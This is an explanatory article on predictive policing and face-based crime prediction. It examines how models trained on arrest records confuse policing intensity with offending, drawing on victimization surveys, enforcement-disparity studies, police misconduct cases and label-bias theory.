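# Predictive Policing and Face-Based Crime Prediction: What Models Learn from Arrest Data

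## What these systems predict and what their data record

Predictive policing uses statistics to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. Most systems produce either place-based forecasts, which identify locations and times where crime looks likely, or person-based scores, which rank individuals by their risk of offending, being arrested or becoming a victim. Separate research has tried to build face classifiers, programs that predict from a photograph whether the person in it is a criminal.

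All these systems learn from police and court records. The records depend on what people did, but also on which acts somebody reported, where officers were and whom they decided to arrest. Much of the dispute over crime prediction is about how much of a forecast comes from people's conduct and how much from policing.

### Early history

People hoped to recognise criminals by measurement long before computers existed. In the 1870s Cesare Lombroso, an Italian army surgeon who became a professor of forensic medicine, based a theory of crime on the bodies of convicts, soldiers and asylum inmates. He claimed that some people were "born criminals", throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and that an examiner could identify them by a sloping forehead, ears of unusual size or an asymmetrical face. He credited the idea to his post-mortem on Giuseppe Villella, a Calabrian peasant accused of theft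 and burglary, whose skull had a hollow at the back that reminded Lombroso of apes.

Lombroso recorded skull dimensions in great detail but never made a rigorous statistical comparison between criminals and everyone else. Charles Goring did so in *The English Convict* (1913) and found no significant differences. Better statistics would not have fixed another weakness in Lombroso's data. His criminals were people the authorities had caught, so a thief who escaped notice would have counted as a normal man.

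In early crime mapping, analysts plotted past offences on a map and judged by eye where they clustered. Police call these clusters hot spots. In its 2013 guide to predictive policing for police departments, the research organisation RAND dates hands-on federal training in mapping software to the mid-1990s. RAND credits William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, with the idea of "predictive policing" as a model for whole departments, which he was promoting by 2008. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, the federal National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop forecasting models in 2009 and backed working programmes in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011.

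Commercial products arrived at about the same time. The best known was PredPol, which academics at two Californian universities developed over six years with the Los Angeles and Santa Cruz police, according to the research group Upturn. RAND explained that the software had sent officers to a parking garage, where two suspects were arrested, because thieves had recently been breaking into cars there. News coverage cited those arrests and often implied that the software could foresee particular crimes.

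PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and was winding down in 2024. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told a workshop that year that many of the first programmes had ended or changed, but that similar analytics are now part of everyday police systems (National Academies, *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). The range of data used has also grown. The news site 404 Media found that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over, according to a September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page.

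### Places, people and faces

In a reply to its critics, PredPol (2019) listed four items that it took from a police department's records: the type of incident, its location, its date and time, and a case number. It used no demographic or economic information and nothing about suspects.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, explain how an algorithm of this kind turns such records into a patrol map. They borrowed the method from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. The software divides a police area into squares 150 metres on a side and estimates, for each square *n* at time *t*, the rate at which crimes occur:

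λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's background rate, which is high if many crimes were recorded there in the past year. The sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. The number θ is how many follow-on crimes an average crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the boost fades. The software estimates μₙ, θ and ω from recorded crimes, and the formula has no term for police activity.

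In the Los Angeles trial, the software recalculated the rates at four each morning and mapped the top 20 squares for each shift. Officers received a printout at roll call, with instructions to "get in the box" whenever they had time and to police what they saw. Their presence was meant to deter offenders.

Offenders tend to repeat what worked before, near the same place and time of day, which gives criminologists a reason to expect this kind of prediction to work for some crimes. RAND thinks this theory fits robbery, burglary and theft by strangers best, and fits vice and violence between people who know each other less well. According to Upturn, PredPol's list of crime types nevertheless included assault and drug crime.

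Other place-based products used more information. HunchLab added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and produced colour-coded zones for patrol. Risk Terrain Modeling identified physical features associated with crime, such as petrol stations that stay open late, so a city could respond by changing the lighting as well as by sending a patrol car.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists prior arrests, previous employment, gang affiliation and behaviour in prison among the usual inputs to person-based scores. Older versions added up risk factors on a checklist, while newer ones use a statistical model to turn the same factors into a percentage chance. Judges often use these scores when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, but police have also used such scores directly. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office kept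 a list of people it expected to commit crimes and sent deputies to check on them more than 12,500 times, according to a newspaper investigation summarised by The Markup (2021).

A face classifier needs only a photograph, and returns a category or a score. Its output is meant to indicate what kind of person is pictured, whereas facial recognition is used to identify the person by matching the image to a known face. In 2016 two researchers in China reported that classifiers could distinguish photographs of men whom the authorities had recorded as criminals or suspects from photographs of other men. If such a tool worked, police could in principle run it on any camera image to choose whom to stop or watch, including people with no record.

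### How a model learns from examples

Most person-based models and all face classifiers of this kind use supervised learning, in which a program learns a rule from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a county wants to predict which defendants police will arrest again within two years of release. It collects old cases and lists what it knew about each defendant at release, such as age and number of past arrests. These facts are the features. The label is whether police arrested the defendant again within two years. The program adjusts a formula until it estimates the label well from the features.

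A model can fit old cases well by memorising their quirks, so developers split the data. They fit the model on training data, such as records of defendants released in 2018, and check it on test data not used to fit it, such as records of defendants released in 2019. Suresh and Guttag (2019) stress in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that developers should not use the test data until the model is final, because otherwise the result will not show how the model performs on new people.

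Several measures describe how well the model did:

- The **base rate** is the share of people who have the outcome. If police rearrest 300 of 1,000 defendants, it is 30%.
- **Calibration** means that the probabilities match what happens. Of 100 defendants whom a calibrated model scores at 40%, police rearrest about 40.
- **AUC** measures ranking. Take one defendant whom police rearrested and one whom they did not, both at random: an AUC of 0.7 means that the model gives the rearrested one the higher score 70% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5.
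- A **false positive** is a wrong alarm, such as a defendant whom the model marks as high-risk and whom police never rearrest. A **false negative** is a miss: the model marks him as low-risk and police do rearrest him.

When an outcome is rare, even a model with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if a city scores 10,000 residents for the risk of an arrest for gun violence, and police will in fact arrest 100 of them, a model that flags 90% of those 100 and 10% of everyone else will flag 90 people correctly and 990 incorrectly. About eleven in every twelve people on the resulting list would be false alarms.

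These measures all compare the model's predictions with the labels. If the model marks a man as high-risk and he robs a shop after his release but is never arrested, the prediction counts as a false positive. If police arrest an innocent man whom the model marked as high-risk, the prediction counts as correct. Testing the model on held-out data does not fix this, because those cases have the same kind of label as the training cases.

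### Offending and its records

Several decisions lie between an act and the record that a model learns from.

| Stage | What it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Offending | A person does something the law forbids | The person's conduct; there may be no record |
| Reported crime | Police file a report of an incident | A victim or witness tells them, or an officer sees it |
| Arrest | Police take a particular person into custody | Officers identify a suspect and decide to act |
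| Charge | The authorities formally accuse that person | A prosecutor, usually, thinks the case worth bringing |
| Conviction | A court records guilt | A guilty plea, or proof at trial |

Cases drop out at every stage, and errors can enter at any stage. Even a truthful report can mislead. RAND gives the example of a department that records a spike in burglaries between seven and eight in the morning. The burglaries may happen at that hour, or shop owners may be arriving then and discovering burglaries from the night before.

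Crime reports often name no offender, so they suit forecasts of places. A score for an individual needs a record that names somebody, usually an arrest or a conviction. PredPol could therefore say in its defence that its information came from victims. That defence is fair for burglary but weaker for drug crime, where there is seldom a victim to call the police and a record is more likely to exist because an officer was there to see the incident. The data do not always show who first reported a crime. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) audited the software's forecasts using crime reports that did not indicate whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the incident.

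Nobody has a complete list of offences to train on instead of arrest data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, think that estimating the risk of true offending directly is difficult and perhaps impossible, partly because unreported crimes never enter administrative records. "Criminality", the supposed trait that face classifiers are meant to detect, is even further from anything measured. To turn it into a label, somebody would have to decide which offences count, how many are needed, and whether one theft at age fifteen still matters at forty.

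Developers therefore use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one they care about. The practice is also common outside policing. Hospitals, for example, have used past medical spending as the label when trying to find the patients in greatest medical need. Label bias results when the gap between the proxy and the true outcome varies systematically across people or places. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* puts the responsibility on the people who chose rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. That seems right, though there are few alternatives for a person-based score.

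### What a model trained on arrests estimates

A model trained on arrests estimates the chance of being arrested. For a person who commits at most one offence in the period, and leaving aside arrests of people who did nothing, that chance is a product:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest, given the offence)

A person's chance of arrest depends on their conduct and on the detection rate, the probability that an offence leads to the record used as the label. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of committing an offence, but one lives where police make an arrest for half of such offences and the other where they do so for a quarter. Their chances of arrest are 10% and 5%. A perfectly calibrated model will score the first person at twice the risk of the second, which is a correct forecast of arrest even though both are equally likely to offend. Differential enforcement means different detection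 rates for the same conduct. Forecasts built on crime reports have a similar problem, but there the detection rate also depends on the public's willingness to call the police.

Arrest data reflect both conduct and policing, so Rutgers Policy Lab's *Predictive Policing* (2026) goes too far in stating that algorithms that learn from historical crime data "don't predict crime; they predict policing patterns." If police detected the same share of offences everywhere, the model would understate everyone's risk in the same proportion and would still rank people correctly. Suresh and Guttag similarly note that purely random measurement errors average out with enough data, but errors that differ between groups do not.

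The size of the distortion in arrest data depends on how much detection rates differ between groups, and its direction depends on whose offences police detect more often. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. But in the paper's own data on violent crimes known to police in 16 states, arrest rates for robbery and assault were generally higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. A model trained on drug arrests and one trained on robbery arrests could therefore misjudge the same two groups in opposite directions.

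## How an offence becomes an arrest record

Suppose a man hits a woman on a city street at night, takes her phone and runs. Whether he gets an arrest record, and later a conviction, depends on many things besides what he did.

### Noticing and reporting

A robbery victim knows about the crime at once, but a shop owner may never notice a small theft. A drug sale has no victim to notice it, so police usually have to find it themselves.

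For crimes with victims, the main US estimates of reporting come from the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers ask a national sample of people aged 12 or over which crimes they experienced in the past six months and whether the police found out. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. Some victims fear reprisal or do not want to get the offender into trouble. Others think that the police would not help, or that the matter is private or too trivial. The share varies widely by offence:

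| Offence | Share known to police, 2023 | Share known to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

The jump for robbery and the fall for rape are both statistically significant by the survey's test, but it is hard to believe that victims changed their habits so much in a year. In 2024 the government gave the old questionnaire to only half the usual sample because it was testing a new one on the other half. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, adds that only about 49% of the people selected answered, and that the published margins of error leave out any bias this causes.

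Survey estimates also depend on how the questions are worded. For 2024, the old questionnaire gave an estimate of 6.7 million violent crimes and the new one gave 8.2 million (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). For rape and sexual assault, the estimates were about 561,000 and 911,000. So there is no firm figure for the number of offences that police never hear about, even for crimes with victims.

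Willingness to call the police also differs between groups, though not in a consistent direction. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites survey evidence that people who think less well of their local police are less likely to report crimes they witness. But Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which police were generally more likely to hear of an incident if the victim was Black.

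### Recording

After someone calls the police, an officer decides whether to write a report and which offence to put on it. The agency's reporting format also affects which offences are counted. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the older format counts only the most serious offence in an incident, while the newer one, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), accepts up to ten. Nearly 2,000 police agencies still used the older format in 2025. If police decide that a complaint is "unfounded", it may not enter NIBRS.

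Officers also have reasons to make crime look less serious than it was. Between 2005 and 2012 the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences, according to Richardson and colleagues. In New York, more than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. An independent audit commissioned by the New York police later confirmed that officers had downgraded reported crimes.

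### Arrest

Police "clear" an offence when they arrest at least one person for it, charge them and hand them over for prosecution. They can also clear it by "exceptional means" if they know who did it and have enough evidence, but something outside their control prevents an arrest. The suspect may have died, or the victim may refuse to cooperate. The FBI reports that in 2025 police cleared 47.4% of the violent crimes they knew about and 17.4% of the property crimes.

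Multiplying reporting rates by clearance rates gives an estimate of the share of crimes that end with a known suspect. The FBI does not count simple assault as violent crime, and without it, police learned of 51% of violent crimes in the 2023 survey and 60% in the 2024 one. If they cleared 47% of those, they cleared about a quarter of all such crimes. The same calculation for property crime gives about one in twenty. Both figures are approximate because the years differ and the survey omits murder and crimes against businesses.

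The robber in the example has a better than average chance of avoiding arrest, because his victim does not know him. Fogliato and colleagues found that police made arrests less often when the offender was a stranger, for every type of violent crime they examined. Arrest also depends on whether victims and witnesses cooperate, how much effort police put into the case, and local law. Some jurisdictions require officers to make an arrest when somebody reports violence by a partner.

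How often a person offends also affects whether they have an arrest record. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of offenders who commit more than 100 crimes a year and run a low risk of arrest for each. If that risk were 1% and independent for each crime, someone who committed 100 crimes would have a 63% chance of at least one arrest, compared with 10% for someone who committed a single crime with a 10% risk. Frequent offenders can therefore be common among people with arrest records, even though those records omit most of their crimes.

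### Charge and conviction

Prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge based on the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the offence, office policy and whether the victim will testify. Sometimes they decide before any arrest. In the data that Fogliato and colleagues examined, just over 10% of rape incidents were closed because a prosecutor declined the case, and another 8% because the victim did not cooperate. A researcher who counted only arrests would miss these incidents, even though police believed they knew who was responsible.

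Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the outcome often depends on the prosecutor's offer and how the defendant weighs the risk of a trial. A defendant who cannot afford bail may plead guilty to leave jail sooner. Conviction records exclude some mistaken arrests, but they also omit many real offences and reflect the effects of plea bargaining.

### Records with no offence behind them

Police also arrest people who have done nothing. A fuller version of the formula for the chance of arrest therefore has a second term:

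P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest, given an offence) + P(no offence) × P(arrest, given no offence)

The second term can be large even when police seldom arrest innocent people, because in most groups people who have committed no offence greatly outnumber those who have. Suppose 20 people out of 1,000 commit an offence and police arrest half of them. If police also arrest 0.5% of the other 980, they make ten correct arrests and about five mistaken ones, so about a third of the arrest records belong to people who committed no offence.

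Some of these records come from honest mistakes, such as a witness picking out the wrong man, and others come from deliberate falsification. Richardson and colleagues cite a former New York narcotics detective who testified that his squad had fabricated drug charges against innocent people to meet arrest quotas. In Baltimore, federal investigations examined falsified reports and planted evidence, and the city's chief prosecutor said that one corrupt unit had affected 1,700 cases. In Chicago, federal investigators found videos that contradicted officers' written accounts, and some of the inaccurate reports had led to false arrests and convictions.

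These cases prove that false records exist, but not how common they are. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests, even for very serious crimes. They could not remove wrongful arrests from their data because nothing in the national records identifies which arrests were wrongful.

### Drug arrests compared with drug use

To find out whether police detect the same conduct more often in one group than in another, researchers need a measure of conduct that does not come from the police. For cannabis, they can use a health survey. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) combines police incident records from 2017 to 2019 with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which people report their own drug use. The police data are limited to incidents in which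 the only offences were using, possessing or buying marijuana.

They estimated the number of days of marijuana use per year among residents of race *r* in county *c* as

C = 365 × Σ (chance of use on a given day × number of residents)

The sum runs over groups defined by sex, age and whether a person lives below the poverty line. The chance of use comes from the health survey, and the number of residents comes from census data. Dividing recorded incidents by C gives a detection rate per day of use. The authors divided the rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents and called the result the enforcement ratio. For example, if police record one incident for every 2,000 days of use by Black residents and one for every 4,000 by White residents, the ratio is 2.

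The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties (72%) and above 5 in 734. It was below 0.8, meaning noticeably heavier enforcement against White residents, in only 38. Some of these ratios are uncertain because many counties have few incidents, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 2 in 1,118 counties.

One possible explanation is that Black users are easier for police to see. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, Black users reported buying marijuana on ten days a month and White users on seven. For their latest purchase, 35% of the Black users had bought in public, compared with 20% of the White users, and 30% had bought from a stranger, compared with 16%. Butcher and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using days of buying in public instead of days of use. The number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell from 1,494 to 574, and the number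 below 0.8 rose to 372.

Buying habits therefore account for part of the gap, but a large gap remains in more than a quarter of counties. Location does not fully explain it either. Over the 2010s the ratio was about 3.5 for incidents in the street and still 2.5 for incidents in a home. Marijuana incidents fell over the decade, but they fell faster for White people, and the ratio rose most in states that had legalised the drug.

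Two assumptions weaken the county figures: that a young Black man above the poverty line uses marijuana as often in one county as in another, and that people tell interviewers the truth. Errors in these assumptions could change a particular county's ratio a good deal, but they would have to be very large and mostly in one direction to produce a ratio above 2 in 72% of counties.

Drug selling is harder to measure because few surveys cover it. In *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (2006), Katherine Beckett, Kris Nyrop and Lori Pfingst studied deliveries of five drugs in Seattle. They asked drug users at a needle exchange about their suppliers and observed outdoor markets. Most people who delivered methamphetamine, ecstasy, powder cocaine and heroin were White, and Black people were the majority only for crack. Yet 64% of the people arrested for delivering one of the five drugs were Black. The researchers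 attributed the gap mainly to the police's focus on crack, which they thought neither public safety nor residents' complaints could explain.

Later researchers disputed this reading of Seattle's drug arrests. Butcher and colleagues summarise them as arguing that police had concentrated on areas with more crime, without regard to race, and had met more minority residents there. This disagreement matters less for judging the records than for judging the police. On either account, a dealer's chance of arrest depended on which drug he sold and where, so the arrests did not accurately reflect who was selling drugs.

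### Speeding tickets and street stops

Speeding allows a more direct comparison, because phones can measure it. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (William Cai and colleagues, 2022) used second-by-second driving speeds from hundreds of thousands of people in ten large US cities to compare where people sped with where police enforced the speed limit. The time people spent speeding was almost unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but enforcement was heavy in a few small areas, which were mostly non-White in some cities and mostly White in others. Averaged over the ten cities and adjusted for actual speeding, enforcement was moderately heavier in non-White neighbourhoods.

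Researchers without such outside data often have to use police records of stops, which list only the people officers stopped. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo explain in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that if officers stop people of one race on weaker grounds, the people in the records are no longer comparable across races, and the usual analysis can hide the bias.

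In an invented example, officers watch 1,000 Black and 1,000 White pedestrians who behave identically. In each group, 100 people give strong grounds for suspicion, and officers stop all 100 and arrest 30. Officers also stop 200 of the remaining Black pedestrians on weak grounds and arrest 10 of them, but stop none of the remaining White pedestrians.

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
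| Observed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 300 | 100 |
| Arrested | 40 | 30 |
| Arrests per stop | 13% | 30% |
| Arrests per person observed | 4% | 3% |

200 stops and ten arrests happened only because of race, but the stop records don't show this because officers kept no list of the people they saw and didn't stop. An analyst who has only those records will see that police arrested 30% of the White people they stopped and 13% of the Black people, and may wrongly conclude that officers treated White people more harshly.

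Knox and colleagues worked out the exact form of this error and re-examined police use of force in records of New York street stops. They found that the usual method can severely underestimate discrimination or miss it altogether. Adding more details about each stop does not solve the problem, because the missing information is about people who were never stopped. The marijuana and speeding studies avoid the problem by measuring conduct with data from outside police records.

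### Violent crime in 16 states

Most violent crimes come to police attention through a victim or witness, so arrests for them depend less on whom officers choose to stop. Police also have less freedom to ignore a stabbing than marijuana possession. Many researchers have therefore preferred to use arrests for violence when checking whether risk scores are fair.

Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein (2018) concluded that arrests for violent crimes could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the argument rests partly on the fact that police lack wide discretion in violent cases. It also has statistical support. The racial mix of offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to police also found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for White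 ones, the opposite of what critics of the police might expect.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the argument on about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016, in the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White, and removed those that police had cleared by exceptional means. These are the shares of incidents that led to an arrest:

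| Offence | Incidents | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

Much of the gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

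For simple assault, the average gap within states was 6 percentage points, compared with 13 in the pooled data. Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into assaults and robberies with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data include too little information about investigations or cooperation to decide between these explanations, and both could be true.

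The authors also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the influence of one factor while holding others constant. The model included the age and sex of the offender and victim, their relationship, weapons, injuries and features of the police agency. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White than for Black robbery offenders, but only 3% to 4% higher for assaults. When the authors refitted the model to different subsets of incidents, the estimate varied and sometimes changed sign. It was typically positive when the victim was White, and weaker or negative when the victim was Black. They concluded that no single estimate of the effect of race could be trusted.

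They reply that Black and White offenders can have the same average chance of arrest without every offender having the same chance. A man who commits a simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to get an arrest record as one who does so in Memphis, whatever his race. This is a good objection to treating arrest as a measure of an individual's violence. As the earlier argument held, though, the overall rates do not suggest that police arrest Black offenders more readily than White ones once they know of a violent crime.

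The data cover only incidents that police knew about. If victims report offenders from some groups more often, that could offset a lower arrest rate and make the racial averages match. Some agencies may also fail to submit incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates and exaggerate the differences between places. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as White, so the comparison provides little information about them.

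### Police misconduct and forecasting data

Biased or false records affect a forecast only if a developer uses them. Richardson and colleagues looked for such use in 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while official investigations or court settlements addressed unlawful or biased policing there. They found that in nine of these jurisdictions, the people building or running a forecasting system had access to records produced by that policing, which they call "dirty data". They describe three jurisdictions in detail, and the evidence is much stronger in some than in others.

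A 2015 report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois found that many of Chicago's street stops were unlawful and fell disproportionately on Black residents. The US Department of Justice then reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional force and the false reports described above. From 2012, the Chicago police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of taking part in a shooting or becoming a victim of one. The inputs included a person's age at their latest arrest and their number of past arrests for violence, drugs and unlawful use of a weapon.

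The connection here is direct because the department fed its own arrest records into the list during years when investigators found serious misconduct. It is not known how many of those arrests were unlawful or false, or how much they changed anyone's score. An unlawful stop that ended without an arrest would not have added to the arrest counts.

In 2011 the Justice Department reported that New Orleans police had made unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and had failed to investigate violence against women properly. It also found racial disparities in arrests of young people that were too severe to be plausibly explained by offending alone. The next year the city signed an agreement with the data-analysis company Palantir. According to slides by two city officials, the system's sources included police reports, calls for service and the cards that officers filled in after questioning people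 in the street.

These slides are good evidence that police records entered the system. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the records first, but secrecy around the project prevented them from checking which years it covered. They also note that the system picked out mainly young Black men, the group that police had targeted. This is weak evidence of contamination, because a system with accurate data on shootings might have picked out the same group. Richardson and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible.

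In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally. The Justice Department had already warned that the office's conduct had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. The office's records may therefore be missing crimes against Latino residents, while they contain too many traffic arrests of Latino drivers.

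The sheriff's office had no known forecasting system of its own. Four cities in the county had used or tested one, and some of them shared data with the sheriff through a regional platform. Mesa, for instance, used the platform and signed a contract with PredPol in 2016. But nobody has confirmed that Mesa gave the sheriff's records to the company, and PredPol said it excluded traffic citations and drug offences from its predictions. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they found no evidence of tainted records in any of the four cities' systems.

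## What a model learns when arrest stands in for offending

Even if every arrest record is truthful, a model can mistake heavier policing for more crime. The earlier formula for the chance of arrest also applies to people who share a set of features *x*, such as age, district and number of past arrests. Leaving false arrests aside,

P(arrest | x) = P(offence | x) × d(x)

The vertical bar means "given", and d(x) is the detection rate for people with those features.

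Arrest data determine the product of the offending rate and the share of offenders caught, but not either factor separately. An arrest rate of 3% could mean that 10% of people offended and police caught 30% of them, or that 30% offended and police caught 10%. Because both possibilities produce identical records, more records of the same kind would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not help an analyst choose between them. The data establish only that at least 3% of these people offended.

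Because some arrests are false, a group's arrest rate doesn't even set a minimum for its offending rate. In principle, a group with a 3% arrest rate could include no offenders. To separate offending from policing, an analyst needs data from outside the arrest records, such as the drug-use surveys that researchers have used to estimate detection rates for marijuana.

### Two districts with equal offending

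Suppose a city has two districts whose residents offend equally often, but police detect three times as many of the offences in District B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 30% |
| Residents whom police arrest | 10 | 30 |
| Model's score for each resident | 1% | 3% |

A model given only a person's district will score everyone in A at 1% and everyone in B at 3%. These scores are perfectly calibrated for arrest and rank people by arrest risk better than guessing. If we pick one arrested and one unarrested resident at random, the arrested one has the higher score in about 38% of pairs, and the two are tied in about 50%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.63. For offending, the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing, because half the offenders live in each district.

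Testing the model on held-out data would not reveal this, because those data would also record the 90 undetected offenders in A and the 70 in B as "not arrested". The model might fail the test if police moved their patrols between the collection of the training data and the test data, but an analyst with only arrest data could not tell whether policing or offending had changed.

A model trained on arrests can rank groups correctly even when detection is unequal. If 40% of A's residents offended and 10% of B's did, arrest rates would be 4% and 3%, and the model would correctly put A first but greatly understate the difference. A model puts the wrong group first only when detection rates differ by a larger ratio than offending rates, and in the opposite direction. How far the model errs therefore depends on how much offending really differs, which nobody has measured.

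### When extra information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved in the 2024 version of their paper that giving a model more information can make the model worse when the label is a proxy, as arrest is for offending. Developers often include all the information they have, assuming that whatever does not help will do no harm.

They start with a causal diagram covering two periods. Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behaviour in the first and second periods, and A₀ and A₁ are their arrests. Written as equations, the diagram is:

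B₀ = βZ + u₀  and  B₁ = βZ + u₁

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + e₀  and  A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + e₁

Enforcement affects arrests with strength α, and behaviour affects them with strength γ. The number β measures how strongly neighbourhood is linked to behaviour. The terms u₀ and u₁ are other influences on behaviour, which tend to persist from one period to the next, with covariance δ. The terms e₀ and e₁ are chance. The model learns to predict A₁ from Z and A₀, without any data on B₀ or B₁.

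Two men, one from each of the districts above, might each have three past arrests. At B's detection rate of 30%, three arrests suggest about ten offences, while at A's rate of 10% they suggest about thirty. If past behaviour is a guide, the man from lightly policed A is more likely to offend again. But a record is partly luck and people change, so among men with the same record, heavier policing still raises the chance of another arrest. A model that uses the district will therefore give the man from B the higher score, which ranks the two men correctly by risk of arrest but incorrectly by risk of offending.

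The paper's supplement quantifies this effect. If neighbourhood has no influence on behaviour (β = 0), the covariance between enforcement and future behaviour among people with equal arrest records is −αγδ. This equals −0.064 when α, γ and δ are all 0.4, as in the paper's simulation. The supplement's formula for the covariance between enforcement and future arrests gives +0.31.

The general theorem covers any true outcome Y, any proxy Y′, a set of features X and some extra features Z. Let Ŷ(X) be the best prediction of the proxy from X alone, and Ŷ(X,Z) the best prediction from both. Then

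E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

E means an average over people. The left side is the extra error in predicting offending from using Z. The difference between the first two terms on the right measures how much Z helps to predict arrest, and it is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, those with higher scores offend more. If they do not, adding Z makes the predictions of offending worse.

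When Z is a single feature and the score changes with it along a straight line, there is a simpler test. A developer should leave Z out if

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

This means that, among people who are alike on the other features, Z goes up with arrest and down with offending, or the reverse. Dropping Z also helps if it has no remaining link with offending. In this linear case, the theorem implies a broader rule. If Z goes up with arrest, dropping it helps whenever its covariance with offending is less than half its covariance with arrest. In the simulation above, that is true for any β below about 0.37.

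A developer can calculate the covariance with arrest from the data but has to make an assumption about the covariance with offending. If arrest differed from offending only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice would be sound and extra information would do no harm.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, all from 2013 to 2019. They trained a simple model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and a complex one that also knew whether the latest arrest had taken place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated it with this formula:

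P(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The researchers varied ρ, the assumed link between district and offending. Outside the heavily policed districts, the formula gives a 30-year-old with two past arrests a 43% chance of offending. Inside them, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

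The simple model had the higher AUC for offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model had the higher AUC when ρ was sufficiently positive. Because the true value of ρ is unknown, this does not establish that location makes real risk scores worse. But a developer who adds location because it improves the prediction of rearrest is relying on an untested assumption about offending.

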